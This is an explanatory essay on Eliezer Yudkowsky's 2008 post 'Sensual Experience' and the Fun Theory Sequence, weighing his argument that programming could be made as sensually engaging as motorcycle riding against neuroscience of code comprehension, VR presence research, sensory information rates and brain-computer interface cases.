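# Yudkowsky's "Sensual Experience": the senses and the body in a good future

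## The essay and the theory of fun it belongs to

*Sensual Experience* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, who posted it to the blog Overcoming Bias on 21 December 2008. It is about how much an activity engages a person's senses and body. Yudkowsky thinks much of what people now do through a screen engages very little of either, and he considers how a better future might fix this. He calls an experience "sensual" to the degree that it occupies the brain's machinery for perceiving and moving. An experience can be sensual in this sense without being sexual or even especially pleasant.

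The essay belongs to the Fun Theory Sequence, a series of posts about what would make a very long life in a very good future worth living. Yudkowsky calls the study of this question Fun Theory. He wrote the posts in December 2008 and January 2009 on the blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and they later moved to Less Wrong, the community site that grew out of it. *Original Sequences*, Bensinger's index of Yudkowsky's blog writing from 2006 to 2009, lists "Sensual Experience" fifth of the 26 essays under Fun Theory. It has been less popular with readers than several of the others, which have received two or three times as many votes.

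Two days before "Sensual Experience", Yudkowsky argued in "High Challenge" that a better life would contain better work rather than no work. The next day, in "Complex Novelty", he argued that people also need a supply of new things to learn. Computer programming meets both conditions about as well as anything people do, because it is hard and keeps presenting new problems. Yet he felt that something was missing from it, and in "Sensual Experience" he tries to work out what.

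### What Fun Theory is for

The sequence replies to the old charge that a perfected future would be boring. LessWrong's wiki entry *Fun Theory* gives the charge in two forms. If people raise their own intelligence far enough, every challenge known today may bore them, and if superhuman machines take care of every need, no challenge will remain. Critics use this charge against research on longer lifespans, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and occasionally the whole idea of progress. Yudkowsky complains that they raise the question of eternal boredom and then don't try to answer it, as though asking it were enough.

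Part of his answer is that people picture the wrong moment. According to *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, a digest of the opening essay, they imagine hearing the good news that they never need to work again, when they should imagine a typical day ten years later. A tired peasant would be delighted to learn of a heaven with golden streets and no labour, but two months later might have very little to do there.

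*Seq Rerun The Uses of Fun (Theory)*, a digest of Yudkowsky's essay of 2 January 2009, lists other uses for the theory. These include keeping up the spirits of people who work for human progress and rebutting the religious argument that a benevolent designer could have made the present world. The last use listed, which ties the sequence to his main work, is to show that human values are many and tangled, so anyone who builds a powerful artificial intelligence must take great care over what it aims at.

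Yudkowsky calls the good future he imagines a eutopia, literally a "good place", to distinguish it from the utopias of literature, which tend to be places where nobody would want to live. In *Eutopia is Scary*, a post of January 2009, he borrows George Orwell's judgment that the Houyhnhnms, the wise horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, are dreary and, like the inhabitants of other utopias, care chiefly about avoiding fuss. He argues that a future that had really improved would alarm a visitor from the present, much as the 21st century would alarm Benjamin Franklin. But he adds that most shocking changes are for the worse, and that a proposal's shock value is no argument for it. The same caution applies to his own strange proposal of new senses.

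Holden Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* later explained more fully why descriptions of ideal worlds go badly. They sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because anything far from the present makes people uncomfortable. Yudkowsky's sequence is mostly about the dullness, and he accepts the alienness as a necessary drawback.

### A mind that can rewrite brains

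The quick move in "Sensual Experience" from video games and motorcycles to redesigning the brain may puzzle readers who don't know the debate that preceded it. In the weeks before the sequence began, Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing on their blog over whether an artificial intelligence could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought this a serious possibility. Someone who holds that view will normally discuss the long run with an intelligence far above the human level in mind, and will regard changing a brain without damaging it as very hard engineering that somebody might actually carry out. In the essay, Yudkowsky asks what would be possible if something were clever enough to do it, and remarks that this would take "not a trivial amount of smartness".

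The same supposition gives Yudkowsky a practical reason to care about the theory. In his guide to the sequence, which the Less Wrong user PeerInfinity copied onto the wiki, he writes that a galaxy shaped by a powerful system with randomly chosen goals would very probably be worthless. Somebody therefore has to know in some detail what a good future contains.

Yudkowsky rejects pleasure alone as the answer. A mind able to edit itself could stimulate its own pleasure centre directly and pursue nothing else, which people in this field call wireheading. *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) already ranked this as the least enlightened course of all. The reasoning on the wiki is that people want many different things, including love, learning, beauty and challenge as well as pleasure, and that a future that maximised any one of these would leave out the rest.

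The strength of that reasoning depends on what people would want after thinking it over. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in his guide, saying that the arguments of Fun Theory come down to asking readers whether, on reflection, this is what they would want for themselves and others. Most people probably recoil from the idea of a life spent as a stimulated pleasure centre, but the appeal to reflection is a weak argument against someone who reflects and still chooses the bliss.

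### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky begins with a tiger. Pressing the "W" key while a picture of a tiger bounds along behind is a thinner experience than running across the savanna with a real one in pursuit. He refuses to explain this by saying that the game is unreal, since a computer screen is as real as a tiger. The differences he points to are physical ones: the simulated tiger is a much simpler thing, it offers fewer ways to interact with it, and less information passes between it and the player, in a form that suits the brain less well. He expects that better technology could close the gap. (A real tiger also has more lasting consequences for the person who fails to outrun it, but he leaves that for another post.)

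Yudkowsky compares writing a program with riding a motorcycle, though he admits he has never ridden one. He doubts that a random moment on the motorcycle feels better than getting a program right on the dozenth try. But programming, he says, doesn't involve the senses. "I win, and I'm happy, but there's no wind on my face." He attributes this to his ancestors never having written code, which leaves him to grasp it with more general and abstract abilities.

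If evolution failed to supply brain areas for programming, perhaps someone could add them. In the third step, Yudkowsky proposes new senses that carry a great deal of information, with new brain areas to receive it, and new limbs with the motor areas to control them. As a hint that a brain can adapt to an unfamiliar limb, he cites a paralysed patient who learned to move a computer cursor by thought.

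Yudkowsky then warns that a sense can make a task absorbing whether or not the task deserves it. People once learned what to eat by taste, and food companies now exploit it to sell snacks. He does not want to abolish taste, and he sees good reasons to keep the senses people started with, if only because their memories depend on them. But he wants readers to stop treating the present set as permanent.

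Yudkowsky closes with a joke from an old chat log, in which someone wishes for "a sensory modality for regular expressions". Regular expressions are a terse notation for describing patterns in text, and they are notoriously hard to read. He offers the joke as a reminder that maybe not everything should be a sensual experience.

### A defence of the body?

Yudkowsky would like abstract work such as programming to be as vivid as running. He describes programming as the closest human beings have come to "playing with the raw stuff of creation", and he asks whether it doesn't deserve to be as sensual as motorcycle riding. His examples of the tiger and the motorcycle can make him seem to side with the body against abstract thought, like writers who urge office workers to get outdoors, but he never suggests that programmers should program less and run more.

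Some of the essay's first readers interpreted it this way and extended the idea. One commenter found programming more engaging than mathematics because a programmer can run code, look at the result and try again. On this account, abstract activities already differ in how easily people can engage with them, even without any changes to the brain.

A summary has contributed to the misreading. In January 2013, when users of Less Wrong were rereading the old posts one at a time, the thread for this essay opened with four sentences from the site's wiki. According to the first, much of the "anomie and disconnect" of modern society (anomie is the sense of having no purpose or shared norms) comes from spending days on tasks, like office work, that people did not evolve to perform. Yudkowsky makes no claim that strong in the essay. He mentions alienation in a single paragraph, calls the link with the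 savanna "a very old observation", and adds that alienation must have a causal mechanism. He does not estimate how much modern unhappiness that mechanism explains, or give evidence that would let a reader estimate it.

The summary also replaces programming, the activity Yudkowsky most admires, with dreary office work. This changes the diagnosis as well as the tone. The summary describes a video game as "a low-bandwidth connection to a relatively simple challenge", which fits the tiger on the screen but fits programming poorly, because there only the connection is low-bandwidth and the challenge is as complicated as anyone could wish. The summary leaves out the warning about taste too. It is accurate on the last point, that future minds could have different senses and richer connections to challenges that never existed on the savanna.

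These sentences may well be Yudkowsky's own. The guide that PeerInfinity copied and the 2013 digest describe the sequence's opening essay in the same words, which suggests that the later summaries came from Yudkowsky's guide. If so, the large claim about modern society is also his, though he made it in passing and without an argument. The essay is better evidence of what he was prepared to defend.

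### The sixth law

On 26 January 2009 Yudkowsky closed the sequence with *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of short pieces of advice for novelists and futurists who want to imagine a world worth living in. In the sixth law, which comes from "Sensual Experience", he asks for a world that fully engages people's senses and bodies as well as their brains. He says that either the world should resemble the ancestral savanna more than a windowless office, or brains and bodies should have changed so that other kinds of complicated challenge engage them fully.

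The law is tidier than the essay and has a different emphasis. Yudkowsky never proposes in "Sensual Experience" that people should return to surroundings like the savanna. He uses the savanna to explain what is missing from screen work, and nearly all his constructive suggestions concern new senses and new brain areas. The law makes a savanna-like world an option in its own right and lists it first. A note in brackets recommends it as the main choice for stories meant to entertain human readers.

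That recommendation is about fiction and does not rank real futures. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky makes similar allowances for storytellers. One law requires that vastly superior minds not overshadow human beings. It also has two solutions, which are to keep such minds off the human playing field or to alter people's emotions so that being overshadowed doesn't bother them. He remarks that stories for a human audience cannot use the second. The difficulty in these cases is that readers have unaltered brains and must be able to care about the characters.

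A separate law does apply to reality, however. In it, Yudkowsky writes that tampering with minds is far more fraught, ethically and technically, than tampering with bodies and environments, and that anyone planning a better world should first see what a change of environment can do. Together with the sixth law, this gives the savanna-like world an initial advantage outside fiction as well, which readers would not have guessed from the essay alone.

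Yudkowsky also does not consider sensory engagement enough by itself. The twelfth law is that a life should not break up into disconnected episodes without lasting consequences. His example is a person who plays one great video game after another. He writes that the games would not add up to a life story, however sensual they became.

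## What makes an experience sensual

Yudkowsky never formally defines a sensual experience, but the differences he finds between the two tigers can serve as a definition. An activity is more sensual when it has more complexity, which includes the number of ways a person can act on a thing; when it has more sensory bandwidth, the information that passes each second; and when its information is closer to native format, the form a brain area evolved to receive.

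### The tiger, factor by factor

The tiger in the game is a fairly simple pattern inside a chip. It does only what it was programmed to do, and the player can respond only in ways the keys allow. A real tiger can limp, lose interest or circle around, and the person facing it can climb a tree, throw a stone or hold still.

The gap in bandwidth between real running and running in a game is just as wide. A monitor shows motion only in a flat rectangle, while real running fills the whole visual field with motion and so engages more of the visual cortex. The runner also feels wind, sun and grass against the shins, and nerves inside the body carry signals about limb position and muscle strain. Yudkowsky expects real running to make far more intense use of the strip of cortex along the top of the brain that handles touch and movement. The runner's output carries more information too, because a runner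 adjusts every stride to the ground while a player only presses or releases the "W" key.

More pixels would not close the whole gap, because an ordinary screen also delivers information in the wrong form. It shows both eyes the same flat picture, so the brain cannot judge depth by comparing two views. The balance organs of the inner ear also signal that the player is sitting in a chair, so Yudkowsky thinks the sense of motion is unlikely to be quite the same as it would be on foot.

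An activity can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Programming is complex but comes through letters on a screen, while a wall of television static delivers a lot of raw signal that nobody can use. Yudkowsky's shorthand is that the real chase would involve "a lot more neurons", but an epileptic seizure also involves a lot of neurons, so we shouldn't rely on this too heavily. The number of neurons is useful only as a rough sign that something complicated is reaching the senses in a form they can use.

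The list does not include being "virtual", which fits Yudkowsky's demand for a causal mechanism behind alienation. A simulated savanna that matched the real one in complexity, bandwidth and format would be just as sensual, and a good simulation could be more sensual than a real office. Engineers can improve all three qualities. If unreality itself spoiled the experience, better equipment could not help, and a person who didn't know that the tiger was simulated would still have to be missing something.

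Yudkowsky sets aside the stakes of the chase to consider only its sensory quality, but the example doesn't isolate that quality very well. Anyone who imagines the two chases will feel the danger along with the wind, and may attribute to the senses a thrill that comes from fear. A cleaner test would compare the game with a run across the same grass without a tiger.

### Pleasure and enjoyment

In ordinary English "sensual" suggests pleasure, and philosophers have a notion of sensory pleasure that is easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's notion of sensual experience. Aydede (2014), in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, counts a pleasure as sensory only if a person feels it solely because of the sensory qualities of the experience. He gives the example of a thirsty person who eats a strawberry on a hot day and likes the taste for itself. He contrasts this with the non-sensory pleasure of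 a farmer who is tired of strawberries but is pleased when he bites into one because the taste means that the crop is ready to sell.

By this test, running from a tiger is intensely sensual, even if it involves no sensory pleasure. Eating a potato crisp gives sensory pleasure but engages very little of the body. Like the farmer, a programmer who finally sees the right output gets pleasure from what the characters on the screen indicate rather than from how they look.

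Philosophers disagree about what makes a sensation pleasant. As Aydede describes the dispute, some think pleasant sensations share a feeling, or at least a tone, much as all sounds have a volume. Others point out that the taste of a strawberry has little in common with a massage, and think a sensation is pleasant because the person likes or wants it. Critics reply that this explanation is circular, since people want such sensations because they are pleasant. Yudkowsky doesn't need to take a side, but on either view, more bandwidth doesn't automatically make a sensation pleasant. A programmer with a rich new sense for code might find it vivid but neutral, or vividly horrible whenever the code was bad.

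Enjoyment is broader than sensory pleasure, and Yudkowsky also distinguishes it from sensual engagement when he concedes that riding may feel no better than fixing a bug. He is comparing an average moment of riding with one of the best moments in programming. An average moment of programming, somewhere around the seventh failed attempt, might feel much worse. Still, the concession shows that he isn't claiming the more sensual activity is always the more enjoyable one. A later commenter on *Sensual Experience* wrote explicitly that "sensuousness isn't the same thing as enjoyment".

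### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Activities differ in how fully they engage the senses and the body, and the difference comes from complexity, bandwidth and format.
2. Programming engages them weakly, because people handle code with general, abstract abilities and have no brain areas that evolved for it.
3. Such engagement makes a worthwhile activity better.
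4. A sufficiently capable mind could give programmers the engagement they lack.

So a good future would make programming as sensual as riding a motorcycle.

The last premise is about engineering, and raises the question of whether to change the brain or its surroundings. Yudkowsky writes mostly about the bandwidth and format of experience, and somewhat about code. He barely argues that sensory engagement is worth having, so a reader can accept everything he says about the brain and still think programming is fine as it is.

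The premise also needs the word "worthwhile". Yudkowsky's warning about taste and snack food shows that he doesn't think engagement improves everything. The commenter who separated sensuousness from enjoyment went further, asking what is so great about programming, or about running from tigers. They answered that programming might help humanity survive, which would be a reason to make it vivid, but that making a useless activity vivid would be a waste.

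### How the brain handles code

Neuroscientists have since used brain scans to test the second premise, that people handle code with general abilities. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 people who read Python, a text-based programming language, and 19 adults who read ScratchJr, a graphical language for young children. In each trial, participants read a short problem and predicted its output. The problem was written either in code or in ordinary sentences that required the same reasoning. Any extra brain activity for the code version should therefore come from reading code, not from doing the sum or rearranging the letters that the code described.

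The extra activity appeared in the multiple demand system, a set of frontal and parietal regions that people use for many kinds of hard tasks. It appeared in both hemispheres and for both programming languages. In the Python experiment, 17 of the system's 20 regions responded more strongly to code than to sentences. The brain's language areas responded less to code than to sentences. Ivanova and colleagues found no region in the multiple demand system that specialised in code. Three regions on the left responded more to Python than to a difficult memory task, but the content of the problems seemed to explain this, and no region did the same for ScratchJr.

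Even after years of practice, programmers still seem to process code with the brain's general executive system. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* reports on fifteen programmers with 5 to 22 years of experience. They, too, used part of this system to understand code, and the regions overlapped with those for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics.

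Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Computer Programming Instruction Rapidly “Recycles” Logical Algorithm Representations in Fronto-Parietal Reasoning Systems*, scanned 22 people who had never programmed, before an introductory course and again at the end of the semester. The participants read algorithms in plain English before the course and in code afterwards. The same populations of neurons represented the algorithms both times. The full study appeared in the Journal of Neuroscience. Rosen (2025), in *Researchers watched students’ brains as they learned to program*, quotes Bedny's conclusion that a programming class "'recycles' your logic brain areas for code".

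These findings support Yudkowsky's guess, but they don't show that programming feels thin, because none of the experiments measured how coding feels or compared it with running or riding. The participants read short pieces of code in a scanner; they didn't write a program or spend an afternoon debugging it. Writing code may also differ from reading it. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use*, which surveys brain-imaging research on programming, mentions a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which writing code involved right-hemisphere regions for spatial ability and planning.

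The only evidence about how programming feels is personal testimony, which varies. One commenter on the essay, a professional programmer, described sensory satisfaction in the sound of typing, the touch of the keys and the sight of a well-made routine. Another had developed something like a sense for code through practice, but found it much weaker than the natural senses and compared it to reading a good description of driving a motorcycle.

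The motorcycle is also a problem for the evolutionary part of Yudkowsky's explanation. Our ancestors never wrote programs, but they never rode motorcycles either, and Bedny lists driving with programming, reading and mathematics among the things human brains did not evolve to do. If novelty were enough to make a task pale, riding would be pale too. Yudkowsky's account can still explain the difference by format, because a motorcycle, though new, delivers speed, lean, vibration and wind to senses that can already process them. The explanation should therefore be that programming is pale because code arrives as symbols, and the lack of a brain area for code matters only because the existing areas get nothing but symbols. This leaves open, in principle, the remedy of putting code into a form the present senses can use, without new brain areas.

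### How much does bandwidth matter?

Virtual reality researchers study something close to sensual engagement, which they call presence, the feeling of being in the place that the equipment depicts. Cummings and Bailenson (2016) combined 115 effect sizes from 83 studies and found that more immersive technology has a medium-sized effect on presence. Tracking the user's movements, giving each eye its own image and widening the field of view all had significantly larger effects than most other improvements, including better pictures and better sound.

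This ranking fits Yudkowsky's account fairly well. Separate images for the two eyes restore the native format of depth. Tracking lets the scene change as the head and body move, which is also a matter of format and gives the person another way to act on the world. A wider view fills more of the visual field. Sharper pictures mainly add detail, and they matter less. Yudkowsky opens his essay with game makers who work constantly on higher resolution and more immersive sound, and on this evidence they were working on the less effective improvements. But a person can feel present in a dull room, so presence isn't the same as engagement or enjoyment. Headsets have also changed a good deal since 2016.

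Bandwidth in the strict sense of information per second faces a harder challenge. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) compare what the senses take in with what people do with it. They estimate that a single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones of one eye about 1.6 billion. To measure behaviour, they count how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives ten bits per second. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft also reach about ten, and Tetris experts about seven. Reading and speech reach up to about 45. The senses therefore take in around a hundred million times more information than people use in their behaviour.

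If people use so little of what reaches them, the savanna's extra bandwidth might go to waste. Zheng and Meister add that the feeling of seeing a scene in rich detail is partly an illusion, which psychologists call subjective inflation. Sight is sharp and colourful only near the centre of gaze, and people assume that the rest is equally vivid because it becomes so whenever they look at it. This assumption may account for some of what Yudkowsky credits to a full visual field.

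Critics reply that the ten-bit figure leaves out most of what a body does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had not counted the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, later made the objection in print. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports their argument that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

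The biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang explains the omission in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026). The measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. A person turning a Rubik's cube makes a few choices per second about which face to turn, but each turn also takes grip, finger position, touch and constant small corrections, which the measure doesn't count separately. Zheng and Meister ignore the force of a typist's keystrokes for the same reason, and they leave out dancing because its information rate would be hard even to define. The rate can also vary. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that in tasks where people matched their movements to what they saw, they processed surprises at a higher rate when the task was harder.

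The ten-bit figure therefore omits most of what separates running from typing. A runner and a typist may make deliberate choices at a similar pace while their bodies do very different amounts of work, so the slowness of choice doesn't refute Yudkowsky. But the critics' reply also creates a difficulty for him, because if much of the extra traffic is unconscious, it is hard to see how it makes the experience more vivid. People don't notice most of the corrections that keep them upright, so the number of active neurons or bits can rise a lot without the person feeling any difference.

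Estimates for the separate senses support the same conclusion. Xie and Alanwar reproduce one from the 1980s that gives vision ten million bits per second, touch one million, hearing and smell a hundred thousand each, and taste a thousand. Zheng and Meister, who measure at the cones, before the retina compresses the signal, give a figure for vision about a hundred times larger. By the 1980s estimate, adding touch to sight increases the total by only about a tenth. The wind on a rider's face would add very little, yet Yudkowsky misses the wind when he is at his desk. If he is right to miss it, which senses take part and in what form must matter more than the number of bits.

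### Books, old games and pen and paper

One commenter thought sensual experience "overrated". They found modern games, with their realistic graphics and thrilling music, more boring than old ones. They preferred Planescape: Torment, a 1999 role-playing game with flat, low-resolution pictures, to anything newer, though they admitted that this might be nostalgia. Their better example was pen-and-paper role-playing, where players sit round a table and describe what their characters do. These games offer very little to see or hear, but the commenter enjoyed them most. They also much preferred books to films.

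Yudkowsky can accept all of this as a point about enjoyment, since he has already said that fixing a bug can feel as good as riding. It is a stronger objection to the premise that engagement is worth having. The role-player is already absorbed, and it is unclear what extra sensory input would add to the evening.

A defender could answer that reading is more sensual than it looks. Xie and Alanwar cite experiments in which the words "kick", "pick" and "lick" activated the regions of motor cortex for the leg, the hand and the face, and others in which silent reading activated areas that respond to voices. A reader takes in a few dozen bits per second from a novel, and the brain supplies much of the rest of the experience. This answer supports reading but raises a problem for Yudkowsky's theory. If imagination can occupy the sensory and motor areas by itself, an activity can be sensual in one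 of his meanings of the word (how much of that machinery it occupies) and not in another (how much information comes in). He treats the two as going together, as they do in running. The answer also wouldn't apply equally to every reader, since about two per cent of people report having no visual imagery.

Zheng and Meister suggest a different reason why people like fast sports. They write that everyday life rarely demands even ten bits per second, and that thrill-seekers find it rewarding in itself to push themselves to that limit. Their examples include skiing, mountain biking and fast video games. On this view, a motorcyclist on a winding road and a StarCraft player at a desk enjoy much the same thing, and the wind is incidental. They make the suggestion in passing and cite no experiment for it, but anyone who takes the appeal of motorcycling as evidence for the value of sensory engagement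 needs to rule it out.

The premise could still be true for people who want what Yudkowsky wants. Someone might enjoy programming, be good at it, think it important, and still prefer a version they could feel. His case depends on readers recognising that wish in themselves. The role-player, who wondered whether they were unusual, doesn't seem to have it, and Yudkowsky gives them no reason to acquire it.

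## Changing the surroundings or changing the brain

A programmer who wants to feel more at work can change the work or change himself. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, express this with a function, fun(x, y), where x is a mind and y is a piece of information. It is true if the mind can turn the information into knowledge and either has never done so before or enjoys the processing for its own sake. A person can therefore have more fun by finding different things to do, which changes y, or by altering their own mind, which changes x.

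The function also allows for old information processed in a new way. Euclid had already proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but Euler could still enjoy finding a different proof about two thousand years later. Redrawing a program as a diagram might be enjoyable in the same way. But fun(x, y) can only be true or false, so it can't express the difference between a thin experience and a vivid one, which is what Yudkowsky cares about.

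### Jobs that use the hands

A nursing student who commented on *Sensual Experience* doubted that modifying the brain was necessary to make some progress. The student had heard about their father's cubicle job and never wanted one like it. They found intensive care nursing intellectually demanding, and also got great satisfaction from mixing drugs, priming intravenous tubing and changing dressings. They guessed that electricians and plumbers had a similar mixture. They placed construction nearer the senses, engineering and science nearer the intellect, and mathematics and programming almost entirely in the intellect. They thought a lot of office work engaged neither the senses nor the intellect.

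For dull office work, the student suggested more colourful offices, more walking and even obstacle courses. They admitted this sounded silly but said it might save time if it kept employees engaged. They also asked whether people needed to do the boring jobs at all.

These changes might improve a working day without making programming any more sensual. The wind on a motorcyclist's face gets stronger as the motorcycle goes faster, so the rider feels what the machine is doing. A desk fan would also blow wind on a programmer's face, but that wind would carry no information about the program. Someone who leaves programming for nursing gets the fuller engagement, but only by giving up the activity that Yudkowsky wanted to enrich. That may be an excellent choice for someone deciding on a career, but it doesn't help someone who wants to program.

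Better tools come closer to what he had in mind. Another commenter described proof assistants, programs such as Coq and Isabelle that check a mathematical proof step by step. The commenter wrote that people who like both mathematics and programming find this way of working "very engaging and even addictive". A proof assistant gives mathematicians the quick response that programmers get when they run their code. It gives them a way to act on the mathematics, though they still see the mathematics as text on a screen.

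### Code as objects in space

The nursing student also wondered whether programmers might one day move symbols in the air, as Tony Stark does in *Iron Man*. This would engage more of the visual cortex than a screen does, as well as the arms. A professional programmer liked the idea and imagined building a program as a live flow chart, stacking functions like blocks, watching data move between them and rearranging the connections by hand.

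Others replied that people had tried visual programming many times and that it had worked only in particular applications. Flow charts are useful as design documents because they leave out most of the detail, but a program has to specify all of it, and a diagram that complete soon becomes too large and tangled to use.

One commenter, whose company was working on a visual editor, proposed a test: use a paint program to draw a complete program that reads twenty entries from a database and picks the one with the highest value in a certain column, showing every operation and data structure. In the commenter's own work, the only effective method had been to give users a large set of symbols to memorise, which amounted to writing ordinary code in an unfamiliar alphabet.

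The best reply was that text might still be far from the best notation. One commenter argued that it would be curious if lines of characters were optimal for a species with such powerful vision. They gave the example of regular expressions, which are really graphs, or networks of connected points, that programmers write as a line of characters. They also praised APL, a language with special symbols for operations on whole tables of numbers. A critic then translated an APL program of about 30 symbols into Matlab, a more conventional language. The Matlab version took about 50 symbols but needed less specialist knowledge to follow.

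The same critic had supervised a master's student who combined text with pictures. If a variable held an image, the student's system showed a thumbnail instead of a line of description. It could also display regular expressions visually, a modest version of the idea in the joke at the end of Yudkowsky's essay. Even so, the critic thought that most visual notations worked for toy examples and failed on large programs. Another commenter mentioned research into better graphical languages but conceded that text still packs more information into the same space.

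The density of the notation matters less here than to a software company, since someone programming for pleasure could put up with a slower notation. The failure on large programs is more serious, because Yudkowsky admires programming for having no limit to the talent it can use, and a notation that only suits small programs would remove much of what he wants to make vivid. Using pictures may also change less in the brain than it appears to, since adults reading the graphical language ScratchJr still relied on general executive regions.

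### A sense for code

Yudkowsky's other remedy is older than the essay. He had earlier described a part of an artificial intelligence he was planning that would perceive code as the visual cortex perceives a scene. In *What is a codic cortex?*, a mailing-list post of 24 May, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he intended the analogy with the visual cortex "to be exact".

Yudkowsky begins with a person reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The reader works out what each line does and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of how the parts correspond. They then start thinking about what the code is supposed to do instead of the code itself, and so miss bugs.

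A mind with a codic cortex would see all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice simple features, then larger ones made from them, before considering what they were for. Yudkowsky compares this to the way a person perceives a knife's edge and its sharpness before thinking about cutting. In code, a simple feature might be an instruction that follows a pointer (a stored address) without checking that it leads anywhere. A human programmer has to remember to look for the missing check, but this mind would see it as directly as people see an edge. It might also perceive high-level qualities such as modularity, or have intuitions about elegance, without having either as a goal.

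He suggests that one way to build up such a perception is to simulate each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. The spread of results would give a rough image of what the line does. Concepts come next, when the mind recognises that all these features fit the abstract shape of tic-tac-toe. Only then could it work in the other direction and imagine new code to fit that shape.

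In Yudkowsky's view, a true sensory modality also has to belong to a larger mind that can form concepts from what it perceives, so skill at a task is not enough to count as having a sense for it. He therefore denies that a spreadsheet is a "budgetary cortex", however well it represents a budget. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined enormous numbers of positions. As Yudkowsky understood its design, it extracted features from single boards but would never detect a pattern that recurred across the whole tree of possible games. Kasparov had no chess cortex either, but he pictured chess positions with his visual cortex and had formed very powerful concepts about them.

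The description leaves the hardest part unsolved. *Sensory modality for code*, a later post on Less Wrong, compares building a sense for code with building a camera system for robot football, which turns a picture into the positions of the ball and the players and discards details such as texture. A sense for code would likewise have to keep what a program does and discard incidental details of how someone wrote it. The post proposes replacing groups of instructions with labelled black boxes, then grouping the boxes, but doesn't find a way for a machine to work out the labels.

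*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) made the idea part of a general theory. Yudkowsky divides a mind into five levels: code (or neurons), sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. New sensory modalities come first in his list of advantages other minds could have over human ones. He takes the fragility of computer programs as a sign of how awkwardly people handle code, and suggests that a mind with a sensory modality for code might program better than people even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive.

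Language models now program well from text, although nobody built them a codic cortex. A purpose-built sense therefore isn't necessary for programming well, but the older claim that one would help could still be true. Training may also have produced something similar inside the models.

In 2000 and 2002, Yudkowsky wanted the new sense for a machine, to make it competent, but in the 2008 essay he wants it for people, to make programming more fun. The earlier writings explain what a programmer with this sense might perceive but give no reason to think perceiving it would be enjoyable.

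### The man who moved a cursor

The essay's only evidence that a brain can adopt a new limb is the paralysed patient who controlled a cursor with his neurons, a case Yudkowsky recalled from an old news story. He calls the man "locked-in", meaning conscious but almost completely unable to move. He first says the neurons that controlled the cursor were in the visual cortex, but in the next sentence he refers to the motor cortex.

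The patient was almost certainly Johnny Ray, a drywall contractor from Georgia who had had a brainstem stroke. The neurologist Philip Kennedy had designed a tiny glass cone containing gold wires, and nearby nerve cells would grow into it. In March 1998 the neurosurgeon Roy Bakay implanted two of these cones in Ray's brain. According to *Turning Thoughts Into Action*, a Washington Post report (Brown, 1999), they scanned Ray while he thought about moving his left hand and chose the part of the motor cortex that became active, so "visual cortex" is a slip.

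The Atlanta newspaper Creative Loafing reported the reply that impressed Yudkowsky. On 24 May 1999, Kennedy asked Ray what he felt as he moved the cursor, and Ray answered "NOTHING". Yudkowsky's essay gives the reply as "It doesn't feel like anything." Kennedy concluded that Ray had now devoted that part of his brain to the cursor and no longer had to think about moving his hand.

Ray's one-word answer is weak evidence for that. He typed about three letters a minute, so if he spelled the answer with the cursor, it took him more than two minutes, and he had good reason not to elaborate. He may have meant that he no longer imagined moving his hand, that he had no bodily sensation of the cursor, or that there was nothing worth reporting.

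At the session Brown watched less than six months earlier, at least, Ray was not steering the cursor by thought alone. One of the two cones was unusable. The other no longer responded to thoughts of moving his hand, but to thoughts of moving his face, which he could still move. His thoughts moved the cursor only to the right. He had recovered a little movement in a toe and a thumb, so he used the toe to move the cursor down and the thumb to click. He took about six minutes to spell "John", and he rated the effort five out of five. He did make real progress. Kennedy, Bakay and colleagues (2000), in *Direct control of a computer from the human central nervous system*, reported that their patient had learned to use the cursor for typing and synthetic speech.

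Later patients have shown more convincingly that control can become easy. *Neuronal ensemble control of prosthetic devices by a human with tetraplegia* (Hochberg, Serruya and colleagues, 2006) describes a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who could use his cursor while holding a conversation. According to Medical Xpress (2020), researchers in San Francisco stopped resetting their interface every day and let it learn along with the user. The user's brain settled into a consistent pattern for controlling it, and quickly returned to that pattern when the researchers reset the interface several weeks later. The researchers hoped such a device would become an extension of the user, like a hand or an arm.

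Users sometimes do feel something when they first gain control. A user named Johnson told Nature (2022) that moving a cursor for the first time "felt like The Matrix". This may have been the thrill of novelty, which would fade as the skill became routine.

Other findings suggest that these users are mostly putting old limbs to new use. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* (2022) describes a woman with tetraplegia who moved the fingers of a virtual hand by trying to move her own. Activity in her parietal cortex still had the structure found in the motor cortex of able-bodied people. This structure persisted across sessions, even though it caused some of the computer's errors. Earlier work suggested that the motor cortex reflects the position of the body part it is moving, so it should also reflect the position of a cursor that the brain treats as a new limb. In *Brain-machine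 interface cursor position only weakly affects monkey and human motor cortical activity*, Stavisky, Kao and colleagues (2018) found that the cursor's position had only a weak effect.

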